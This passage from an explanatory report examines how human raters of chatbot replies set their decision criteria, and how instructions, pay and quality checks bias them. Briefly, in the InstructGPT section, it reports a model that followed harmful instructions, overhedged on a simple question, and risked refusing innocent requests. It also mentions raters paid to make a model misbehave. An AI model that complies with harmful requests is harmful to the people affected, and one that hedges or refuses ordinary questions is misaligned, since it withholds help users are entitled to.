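A difference in criterion doesn't prove a difference in stakes, because judges may also differ in how common they think faults are. A and B would behave exactly as they do if both errors were equally bad for each of them, but A thought that two thirds of outputs were faulty and B thought that one third were. The organisation can ask each judge to estimate the fault rate, tell everyone the true figure, and measure again.

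**Rare faults.** People miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity moved the criterion towards "no target" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations and had no clear effect on sensitivity. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so this average may be too high. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

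Part of this shift is sensible. If 5% of outputs are faulty and the two errors are equally bad, the best criterion for a judge with a *d′* of 1.81 is +1.63, which means missing about 77% of the faults. A criterion of zero would be best only if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Payoffs should therefore offset rarity, and Navalpakkam and colleagues found that higher rewards for detection restored people's performance on rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, also found that rewards reduced the effect of rarity, although rarity had the stronger influence.

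Other remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. An undo button is therefore a simple way to find out how many of a judge's misses are slips.

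Gold items can make faults seem more common. Adding 60 faulty and 60 acceptable gold items to 1,000 outputs with a 5% fault rate raises the share of faulty items to almost 10%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays that contained the letter, followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that detection improved because the letter seemed more common. Judges may therefore catch more faults during a test than they normally would, but comparisons between them are still fair if they all get the same mix.

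Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Kunar and colleagues asked people to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers, while most people missed 20%. That group then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, with no significant change in sensitivity. A manager who mentions only misses could shift a judge's criterion in the same way, even if everyone is paid the same.

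In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some participants also saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered their criterion, *c*, by between 0.19 and 0.34, making them more willing to say that the theme was present, but had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. Judges who are shown different information may therefore differ in how readily they say yes, even if their stakes and skills are the same.

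**Fatigue and haste** can lower sensitivity as well as shift the criterion. If judge A began approving a fifth of outputs without reading them, A's hit rate would fall to 72% and the false alarm rate to 24%. A would look more balanced, because *c* would move from −0.38 to +0.06, but *d′* would fall from 1.81 to 1.29. Comparing gold results from the start and end of shifts would reveal this. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decline in vigilance seen in laboratories may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, so an organisation should check whether its judges get tired rather than assume it.

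A single criterion poorly describes a judge who treats the same item differently on different days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

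In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so these inconsistencies didn't cancel out. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An organisation could easily mistake inconsistent raters for people with a reason to approve.

Ghafouri and colleagues think many of the inconsistent ratings come from people with no settled view. They consider inattention as an alternative, but report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. The scale itself may explain part of the link with leniency, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The test of rewording also used only seven pairs of prompts. Still, repeating a few items some weeks apart is an easy way to find out whether a judge has a stable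 criterion.

Repeating items won't identify a judge who consistently applies different values or standards. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Calculating *c* separately for each kind of fault helps to identify these differences. If two judges differ on whether a tone is rude but agree on wrong dosages, they probably have different standards. If they differ by the same amount on both, they more likely have different stakes or different beliefs about the fault rate.

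### Changing the payoffs at random

The decisive test is to assign judges to payoff schemes at random. Under one scheme, the penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm, and under the other the ratio is reversed. All the judges get the same items, screens, instructions and feedback, and know the true fault rate. If judges respond to their stakes, the two groups' criteria should diverge while their sensitivity stays about the same. The organisation should run the test on old outputs, so that no customer or patient receives a reply approved by a judge with a reason to overlook faults.

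*Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making* (2025) found this pattern in a laboratory. Participants gave yes-or-no answers about two locations. At one of them, the experimenters sometimes paid more for a correct "yes" and sometimes more for a correct "no". When a correct "yes" paid more, *c* was 0.46 lower at that location than when a correct "no" paid more, but only 0.07 lower at the other location. The change in sensitivity did not differ between the two locations.

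For judges with a *d′* of 1.81 and a set of outputs that is half faulty, the best criteria under the 4:1 and 1:4 schemes are −0.77 and +0.77. The actual gap between the groups will probably be smaller. If criteria within each group have a standard deviation of about 0.4, then 15 judges per group, each judging 60 gold items of each kind, give about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.46. More extreme schemes may not work better. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* raises the possibility that people avoid the best criterion when it would mean giving nearly the same answer every time.

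This experiment shows whether payoffs can shift the judges' criteria, but not whether unequal stakes caused the differences that the organisation first noticed. To test that, the organisation can give identical payoffs to a random half of the contract raters and a random half of the staff pharmacists, and leave the others on their existing terms. If the gap between the two roles narrows only among those given identical payoffs, unequal stakes caused at least part of it.

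If the gap doesn't narrow, the new payoffs may have been too small to matter. A few euros won't outweigh a pharmacist's fear of an incident review. The organisation should ask the judges afterwards what they had expected to lose from each error. If they understood the payoffs and considered them large enough to matter, the organisation should next investigate their standards and their beliefs about the fault rate.

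## Writing instructions that give every judge the same costs

Suppose three pharmacists check a chatbot's replies under the instruction "Flag anything concerning, and skip any you're not sure about." Ben flags every reply with even a small chance of a fault. Chloe flags only what would alarm most pharmacists. Ana skips a third of her queue. All three earn the same salary, but each has a different idea of which mistakes the hospital would hold against them. To prevent this, the instruction has to specify how bad each kind of error is, what to do when unsure, and when skipping is allowed.

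### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because whether someone broke it depends only on the facts. A ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard, because someone must first decide what counts as excessive. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested both kinds of instruction on 307 people recruited online. Each person received one of three instructions at random, then labelled the same 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. Half the entrances were barrier-free.

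| Instruction | What made an entrance barrier-free | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | No steps, though a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm was allowed; any ramp had to be safe, easy to use and fitted with a handrail | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, though a small doorstep or kerb was allowed if technically necessary; any ramp had to be safe and easy to use | 76.8% |
| Standard | Wheelchair users could enter without another person's help | 74.9% |

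Laux and colleagues also offered some participants in each group a £3 bonus for getting at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers right. The full rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points over the standard, a relative increase of about 14%. The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, which they report as a 3% increase. Only people with the full rules improved significantly when offered the bonus. People with both the full rules and the bonus were the most accurate. Their accuracy is listed as 87.5% in the abstract, but as 86.7% three times in the main text and 87% in a figure caption, so 86.7% is probably right.

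The bonus gave people a reason to improve. Someone who was right 75% of the time had about a 53% chance of earning it, compared with about 85% for someone who was right 86% of the time. But people without the full rules could not have found out that a ramp needed a handrail by being more careful.

People took longer per image with the rules (2.95 seconds) than with the standard (2.56), and longer with the bonus (3.14) than without it (2.47). Over 100,000 images, the rules would add about 11 hours of work and 10,700 correct labels. The bonus would add about 19 hours, up to £3,000 in payments and 1,900 correct labels. Laux and colleagues didn't measure what it took to write the rules, but an organisation has to write them only once. This is why legal scholars favour rules for frequent, similar cases and standards for rare, varied ones.

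Participants made most of their mistakes on entrances with barriers. They labelled 60% of those entrances correctly with the standard and 76% with the rules. The overall averages imply that they labelled about 90% and 95% of barrier-free entrances correctly. If we count reporting a barrier as flagging, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about 1.5 to 2.4, while the criterion (*c*) stayed at about +0.5. So the rules seem to have made people better at telling the two kinds of entrance apart, without making them more inclined to report a barrier. None of the three instructions mentioned which error was worse. An organisation that wants to shift its judges' criterion has to state how bad each error is, as well as define a fault.

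Laux and colleagues acknowledge that they labelled the photographs using the same rules they gave to one group, so the rules were also the answer key. A participant who thought that a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible counted as wrong. They reply that people with the rules still made errors, that differing views of accessibility are undesirable, and that the rules came from German building codes. The experiment can't show that a definition is good, but an organisation that has already chosen its definition of a fault can still rely on the results, because it wants judges to apply that definition.

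### Asking about a feature or about a violation

The form of the question can also change how readily people flag violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or short texts for each code. Twenty people judged whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the code. Another 20 read the code and judged whether the item violated it. If someone in the first group reported any of the three features, the researchers counted that as a violation.

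People who answered the question about the code found fewer violations, though in principle the two methods should give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different answers on 38% of the images, and on 63% of those whose features people often disagreed about.

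Part of the gap could come from asking three questions instead of one. If people wrongly answer "yes" to 5% of feature questions, about 14% of harmless items will appear to violate the code. But that can't easily explain the whole gap, because people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The gap also remained when the first group was given context, such as the fact that the meals were supposed to be healthy.

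Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh errors differently when describing features than when reporting violations. Getting a feature wrong only misdescribes an object, while wrongly reporting a violation could harm someone. Suppose a judge considers a false alarm and a miss equally bad when describing a meal, but a false alarm twice as bad as a miss when accusing a school of breaking the rules. The certainty needed for a "yes" then rises from one half to two thirds, so a judge who is 60% sure that the meal is high in sugar will say "yes" to the feature and "no" to the violation. This interpretation fits the direction of the results, but the researchers didn't measure how bad people considered each error.

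If half a panel answers "Does this reply omit a warning?" and the other half answers "Does this reply break our safety policy?", the two halves may apply different criteria even if they are paid identically. All judges should therefore get the same question, but it is harder to decide which one. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a model meant to judge violations should be trained on people's judgments of violations. When they trained models on answers to the first kind of question, which asks only whether a feature is present, the models flagged too many violations and lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted.

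Their argument is strongest when the aim is to reproduce how people normally apply a rule, including the benefit of the doubt they give. An organisation that has already decided how bad each kind of error is has good reason to ask judges about features, because it can then decide for itself how much evidence justifies a flag. It shouldn't treat one judge's "yes" as proof of a violation.

### When the priorities change between training and testing

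Instructions for raters often have to rank several goals. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters labelling training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the researchers "really care about".

Suppose a user asks for an advert claiming that a herbal tea cures arthritis. One answer is a persuasive advert that makes the false claim, and another leaves it out. A rater who followed the training priorities would probably prefer the first answer, and one who followed the evaluation priorities would prefer the second. Neither would have made a mistake, but if a developer mixed their ratings, the difference would look like ordinary disagreement about quality.

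Ouyang and colleagues did not put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they worried that it would also start refusing innocent ones. They also expected different applications to need different levels of caution. But they describe the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. The training priorities probably contributed to this, though they note that the exact effect of different instructions needs more study.

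The evaluation instructions came closer to stating costs. Raters were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases, but they could choose a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task wasn't in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. If two answers were similarly helpful but had different faults, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm users, or mark a tie if this was unclear. These instructions establish which quality takes priority in each case, but two raters can still disagree about what "much" and "slightly" mean.

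A general instruction to reward doubt can also make a model hedge too much. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and they suspect this is partly why their model overhedged. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. A better instruction would have named the opposite error too, for example by telling raters to penalise hedging when the answer is clear.

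Some questions are so vague that stating the costs of errors doesn't help. Raters on the same project initially had to decide whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

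### What judges should do when unsure

More recent projects have handled doubt in different ways. For the Chinese reward models described in *Cheems* (2025), raters could mark two answers as equally good, and they had to highlight problematic passages. Guidelines for particular prompts explained how to balance the criteria for each task. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers discarded a pair of answers if the rater couldn't tell which was better. In *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, raters judged answers mainly on correctness and helpfulness and used secondary criteria to separate close cases. They could skip ambiguous items, up to 40% when ranking answers and 5% when rating them.

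These choices affect what a model learns. In the standard reward model, a tie is evidence that two answers are about equally good, while a discarded pair provides no evidence. A forced choice between answers that the rater can't tell apart is nearly random, and the developer can't distinguish it from a real preference. A limit on skipping can also force raters to guess. If 10% of a rater's items are ambiguous and the limit is 5%, the rater has to guess on half of the ambiguous items.

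Raters may also be unsure because they lack expertise. Google used to tell contractors who evaluated its Gemini models "please skip this task" if a prompt required expertise they lacked, Android Authority reported. In December 2024, Google told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic that its contractors should no longer skip such prompts, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. A rater who knows no medicine can still judge whether a medical answer is clearly written. But if the form doesn't let them record "I can't judge the medical content", a guess will look the same as an expert's verdict.

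The organisation can work out when a skip is worthwhile. Suppose a false alarm costs a hospital 1 unit, a miss costs 4, and sending a reply to a second pharmacist costs 0.6, including the delay and that pharmacist's own errors. Skipping then has the lowest average cost when the chance of a fault is between 0.15 and 0.4. If a second opinion costs more than 0.8 units, doubt alone is never a good reason to skip, because either approving or flagging will cost less on average.

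Judges will be tempted to skip everything that isn't obvious if skipping has no consequences for them, and to guess if each skip loses them income. They therefore need to know when to skip and what will happen to them if they do.

### Gains and losses

The same payoffs can also seem different depending on how an organisation presents them. For example, it could describe the same bonus scheme for checking replies by saying that the judge starts with €4 for each reply and loses money for errors, or that the judge starts with nothing and earns money for each decision.

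| Decision | Reply | Described as a loss | Described as a gain | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Sound | Lose nothing | Earn €4 | €4 |
| Approve | Faulty | Lose €4 | Earn nothing | €0 |
| Flag | Sound | Lose €1 | Earn €3 | €3 |
| Flag | Faulty | Lose nothing | Earn €4 | €4 |

The final amounts are identical, and the decision threshold is 0.2 in both cases. At that threshold, approving and flagging are each worth €3.20 on average. Flagging is safer because it always leaves the judge with at least €3.

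The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people usually prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will often gamble to avoid a loss. If this pattern holds for judges, those who read the second description will tend to flag borderline replies, and those who read the first will tend to approve them. The effect could reverse under a different payoff table, so no description is neutral in every case.

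Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between asking participants whether items violated a code and asking whether they complied with it. But that change affected only how the question described the item, not what the judge stood to gain or lose, so it doesn't show that the two bonus descriptions would work equally well. The simplest precaution is to give all judges the same description. It should be short, since explaining a payment formula can distort what judges report.

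### Rewriting one instruction

Here is one way to rewrite the instruction that confused Ana, Ben and Chloe. It assumes that each pharmacist decides alone, that the hospital considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, and that asking for a second opinion is about as bad as a false alarm.

| Point to settle | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a fault | "Flag anything concerning" | "A reply is faulty if it gives a wrong dose, omits a serious interaction or tells a patient to delay urgent care. Ignore tone and spelling." |
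| Cost of each error | Not stated | "Approving a faulty reply is four times as bad as flagging a sound one. We count both as errors." |
| Doubt about the reply | "Skip any you're not sure about" | "If you think the chance of a fault is 1 in 5 or higher, flag the reply. If it is lower, approve it. Don't skip a reply just because it is a close call." |
| Skipping | "Skip any you're not sure about" | "Skip a reply only if you lack the knowledge or language to judge it. Choose the reason from the list, and another pharmacist will check it." |
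| Consequences for the judge | Not stated | "You get the same pay and the same time credit for approving, flagging or skipping. We review errors using the 4-to-1 ratio above." |

The instructions include "We count both as errors" because judges who hear only about misses may conclude that false alarms don't matter. They also state the 1 in 5 figure, which follows from the 4-to-1 ratio, so that judges don't have to calculate it. The final row has to be true, because if a pharmacist still gets a complaint after every flag, the written ratio won't describe the pharmacist's real stakes.

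The second and third rows need to change for a panel that votes. For the 11-judge panel described earlier, the instruction could read: "Vote 'sound' or 'faulty', whichever is more likely. We have already allowed for misses being worse by requiring seven approvals."

The hospital can test the new text by asking each pharmacist what they would do with a reply that they think has a 30% chance of a fault. Everyone should answer "flag it". The hospital should also test the screen layout. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) found in experiments that people labelled hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. Judges who read the same words in different layouts may therefore not be doing the same task.

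### When the rule itself is wrong

Detailed rules can make each judge more accurate but the panel less accurate, because they can replace many different mistakes with a single shared one. Suppose 11 judges follow a vague standard, each is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 97% of the time. If a detailed rule makes each judge right 86% of the time, but they all make the same errors, the majority will also be right only 86% of the time.

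This objection is serious, but 97% is too high a figure for vague standards. People who share a standard can share a misunderstanding, such as not realising that a ramp needs a handrail. In the experiment by Laux and colleagues, people with the standard correctly labelled 60% of the entrances with barriers and about 90% of those without. Even if errors are independent within each of these two groups of images, a majority of 11 people with the standard would be right only about 88% of the time overall. A majority of 11 with the full rules would be right between 86% and 99% of the time, depending on how many errors they shared. The rules therefore do worse than the standard only if the judges share nearly all their remaining errors.

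A written rule is also easier to correct than a shared assumption, if someone notices the error. Gold items won't reveal it if the organisation used the same rule to label them. The organisation needs a check that doesn't depend on the rule, such as a specialist who reviews a sample of replies without seeing the rule, or records of what later happened to patients. Judges can help if the form includes a box for reporting that the rule gives the wrong result. A pharmacist who sees that following the hospital's rule would endanger a patient should flag the reply and tick the box. The hospital should not count that flag as an error until someone has reviewed the rule.

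Organisations can also standardise the costs of errors without prescribing how judges find faults. Laux and colleagues note that standards leave more room for expertise, which matters in fields such as medicine. A hospital can tell every pharmacist that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, while letting each one decide which references to consult and which interactions to look for, so their observations stay varied.

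## How raters' pay and quality checks favour some answers

The rewritten instruction promised the pharmacists the same pay and time credit whether they approved, flagged or skipped a reply. Many paid raters have no such promise. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers at 28 firms between April and July 2025. Only 14% said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so its percentages may not hold for raters in general. But the rules respondents describe show how ordinary management can make one answer safer for a rater than another, often without anyone intending it.

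### Pay per task and pay per hour

Suppose a rater checks a chatbot's replies and values their time at €15 an hour (€0.25 a minute). Reading and approving a reply takes two minutes, while flagging takes six because the rater has to write a reason. The table shows what the rater earns minus the value of the time spent. The payments don't depend on whether the reply is faulty, so each figure is the same in both columns of the payoff table.

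| Scheme | Approve | Flag | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 per reply | +€0.50 | −€0.50 | Approve |
| €15 an hour, no limit | €0 | €0 | Neither |
| €15 an hour, at most five paid minutes per reply | €0 | −€0.25 | Approve |
| €15 an hour, reply expires unpaid after five minutes | €0 | −€1.25 | Approve |

When raters are paid per task, flagging a reply costs them €1 more than approving it, as it did for the contract rater described earlier, because they spend four minutes writing a reason. Gold items can offset this only with large penalties. If one reply in 20 is gold, the penalty for failing one has to exceed €20 before the rater gains by flagging a certain fault. If wrongly flagging and wrongly approving a gold item each carry a €40 penalty, a rater who wants to maximise pay should flag only when the chance of a fault is at least 0.75. Paying an extra €1 per flag is simpler, but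 the amount has to match the time the writing actually takes. If the reason takes only one minute to write, the extra €1 makes flagging pay better than approving.

The cost of a flag also depends on how much work is waiting, because four minutes of writing cost a rater €1 only if the rater could have spent them on other paid work. In the union's survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 30% said they were paid for that time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South averaged 7.8 unpaid hours in a 22.7-hour week. A rater paid per task may therefore flag more readily when the queue is empty than when it is full.

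Companies that supply raters know about some of these effects. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, warns clients in its guide *Incentive Structures* that pay per task encourages people to take shortcuts and skip difficult items. It recommends hourly pay. Mercor has a commercial interest in that advice because it takes a percentage of what raters earn, but it also admits that hourly pay gives people no reason to work quickly. One remedy it suggests is to cap the paid time per task, though it says a cap will discourage people from taking on complex tasks.

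Another remedy is surveillance, though monitoring software can show only whether a rater is active, not whether the rater's verdict is right. The Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026) follows Katya, an unemployed copywriter whom Mercor required to install such software before she could start. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the tracking of raters on Outlier, a platform run by the labelling firm Scale AI. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. It also reports that regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

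Both kinds of time limit in the table exist in practice. A Google rater employed through the outsourcing firm Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five paid minutes to check YouTube videos that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, five were unpaid. A former Outlier rater described tasks that expired after an hour, with no pay for the time already spent. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet average estimated times, more than half said these were often too short for accurate work. OnLabor (2023) summarised a Bloomberg investigation in which Google's subcontracted raters, some earning $14 an hour, also said they lacked the time to check chatbot answers about medicine doses.

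Time limits favour rejection rather than approval when a rater can reject a reply with one click but has to correct small errors before approving it. When raters compare two answers, time limits favour the one that looks better at a glance, such as the longer or more neatly formatted one. Outlier also gave some raters two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them nothing if it didn't. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater at the end of those two hours would lose $30 if a borderline response didn't count as misbehaviour.

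These accounts come from workers with grievances, and none measures how much the rules change people's verdicts. The best evidence that such rules can change verdicts is the experiment by Beck and colleagues described earlier, in which participants flagged fewer figures when they had to correct the ones they flagged.

### Limits on skipping

Skipping adds a third row to the payoff table. Suppose the rater earns €1 per reply, and a skip takes one minute and pays nothing.

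| | Acceptable reply | Faulty reply |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +€0.50 | +€0.50 |
| Flag | −€0.50 | −€0.50 |
| Skip | −€0.25 | −€0.25 |

Approving pays best, but conscientious raters won't approve a reply they believe is faulty. Skipping costs them less than flagging, so letting raters skip freely can keep faults out of the record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are faulty, and raters skip half of those but only 5% of the acceptable ones. Of the 905 replies that remain, 50 are faulty, so the fault rate appears to be 5.5% instead of 10%. More than 60% of the survey's respondents said short time estimates made them skip tasks or pass them to someone else at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week.

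Banning skips removes the table's bottom row, so a rater who can't judge a reply must either approve it or find a fault to write about. Approving it again takes less work. Google's ban, described earlier, applied even to specialised questions about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", as quoted by Android Authority. For a layperson, those parts are likely to be the spelling, tone and structure, so a fluent reply with a dangerous error may score well.

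The ban on skipping does stop raters from avoiding hard items to save time. The pharmacists' rewritten instruction addresses this by allowing skips only for replies that raters lack the knowledge or language to judge. An organisation should also compare the fault rate among skipped items with the rate among the rest. If skipped items contain many more faults, the chatbot's apparent quality depends partly on which items raters skipped.

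### Unpaid rejected work

Some platforms let a reviewer reject a rater's work and withhold payment, so the rater's income depends on what the reviewer thinks of the reply. Suppose reviewers read quickly, approving 95% of acceptable replies and 60% of faulty ones, and a rater earns €1 only if the reviewer agrees. Ignoring the time each answer takes, the expected payments are as follows.

| | Acceptable reply | Faulty reply |
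|---|---|---|
| Approve | €0.95 | €0.60 |
| Flag | €0.05 | €0.40 |

A rater who is certain that a reply is faulty still does better by approving it. Written reasons help if reviewers read them. If a good explanation persuaded reviewers to accept 90% of flags on faulty replies, flagging would pay better once the chance of a fault reached 0.75, which is still above the 0.5 threshold for a rater who loses equally from both errors.

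This pressure is strongest when a rater knows more than the reviewer. A former Outlier rater with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer with no such expertise had marked them down. When raters made such complaints, managers advised them to raise their average by completing more good tasks instead of appealing. Another worker said that people often never learn why a task was rejected. In those conditions, a rater's best guide to the next answer is what reviewers usually accept.

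Employment status affects how much pay raters can lose when their work is rejected. In May 2025 a proposed class action in California accused Surge AI, a labelling firm whose clients include Meta and OpenAI, of wrongly treating its annotators as independent contractors. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the annotators lack protections such as a minimum wage, according to the lawsuit. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the annotators, also alleges that Surge AI didn't pay them for training. The allegations don't concern biased ratings, but a worker who is owed a minimum wage for every hour would lose less when a reviewer rejected a task, and so would have less reason to give the answer the reviewer expected.

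### Selecting raters by agreement

Many projects choose or keep raters based on how often they agree with researchers, an expert or other raters. A rater's payoff then depends on whether their answer matches what someone else believes, rather than on whether it is true.

| | Researchers think it acceptable | Researchers think it faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Counts towards being hired | Counts against being hired |
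| Flag | Counts against being hired | Counts towards being hired |

An applicant who wants the job has an incentive to give the answer that researchers probably expect. But selection can bias a panel even if every applicant answers honestly. Suppose a hiring test has 50 replies, and 15 contain a subtle fault that the researchers missed. An applicant who misses all 15 faults but makes no other errors agrees with the researchers every time. An applicant who notices all 15 and makes no errors agrees on only 35 of the 50, or 70%, and fails if the pass mark is 75%. The resulting panel will agree with the researchers partly because the test excluded people who could have corrected them.

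Agreement is a more reasonable test when the items have clear answers. When the answers being compared are similar in quality, it is also a poor measure of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple model in which a rater considers some share of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose that 70% of careful people, experts included, prefer answer A to answer B in every pair. A fully careful rater will agree with an expert 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a rater who is careful on only 80% of the items will agree 56.4% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting this difference, at a one-sided 5% significance level, requires about 5,900 expert checks.

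Liu, Wang and colleagues applied a less pessimistic analysis to four real datasets. They calculated the lowest error any test could achieve, even one designed with knowledge of how people in general would answer each item. For three of the datasets, they found that a company would have to inspect between 100 and 500 of a rater's labels. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company checks the work weekly, it might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

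One proposed check is to give raters some items twice and measure whether they answer consistently. The model assumes that a careful rater occasionally changes their answer, while a rater who chooses at random repeats it only half the time. If careful raters repeat their answer 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of items and chooses at random on the rest will repeat theirs 86% of the time. About 70 repeated items are then enough to distinguish that person from a rater who is always careful. The check doesn't penalise unusual opinions, and the company doesn't need an expert.

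But consistency checks also favour some answers. The model assumes that careless people choose at random, but a rater who approves every reply or always prefers the longer of two answers is perfectly consistent. Swapping the order of the answers when a pair reappears will catch someone who always picks the left one, but not someone who always picks the longer one. Consistency checks therefore need to run alongside gold items that raters with a fixed habit would get wrong.

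### Removal and pass marks

A platform that removes raters after they fail too many gold items puts their future income at stake, and the amount varies from rater to rater. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that around 1,400 people rated Google's AI products for GlobalLogic in 2025, and that those hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages. *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* (Outlook Business) gives hourly pay of $28 to $32 for the first "super raters", who usually had advanced degrees, and $18 to $22 for later agency hires.

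Suppose two super raters doing the same job earn $30 and $20 an hour, work the survey's median of 29 hours a week, and could each earn $15 an hour elsewhere. Removal would cost the better-paid rater $435 a week and the other $145, so the same failed item puts three times as much money at risk for the better-paid rater. Pay varies much more across the industry. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count from December 2026, shows median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour at one firm to $300 at another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising $400 for attorneys. A lawyer with a thriving practice might still lose less from removal than a generalist with no other work.

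Raters also have less to lose if they expect the work to disappear anyway, and the threat of removal gives them a reason to be accurate only if they believe accuracy will protect them. Katya's first project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. One former Outlier rater was suspended for three months, apparently because of an automated flag, and had no formal way to appeal.

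A pass mark also gives raters on the same pay different stakes in the same reply, depending on their earlier scores. Suppose a bonus requires 20 correct answers out of 25 gold items. After 24 items, a rater with 19 correct needs the last one to get the bonus, while a rater with 22 has already earned it and a rater with 15 can't. If the gold items are well hidden, raters won't know exactly where they stand, but those who suspect they are far from the mark will still have less reason to try.

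*How Humans Help LLMs* and the paper on golden questions by Liu and colleagues both analyse such bonuses with a principal-agent model, in which the rater weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort of working carefully, which the company can't observe. The company can measure quality with gold items or, as *How Humans Help LLMs* proposes, with repeated ones. Both papers examine how much worse off the company is than if it could observe the rater's care directly, and how quickly that gap shrinks as it checks more items.

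More checking helps less than you would expect from ordinary statistics, because raters adjust to it. One way to see this is to compare a check of 25 items with one of 400, both with a pass mark of 80%.

| Rater's accuracy | Chance of passing with 25 items | Chance of passing with 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 84% | 80% | 99% |

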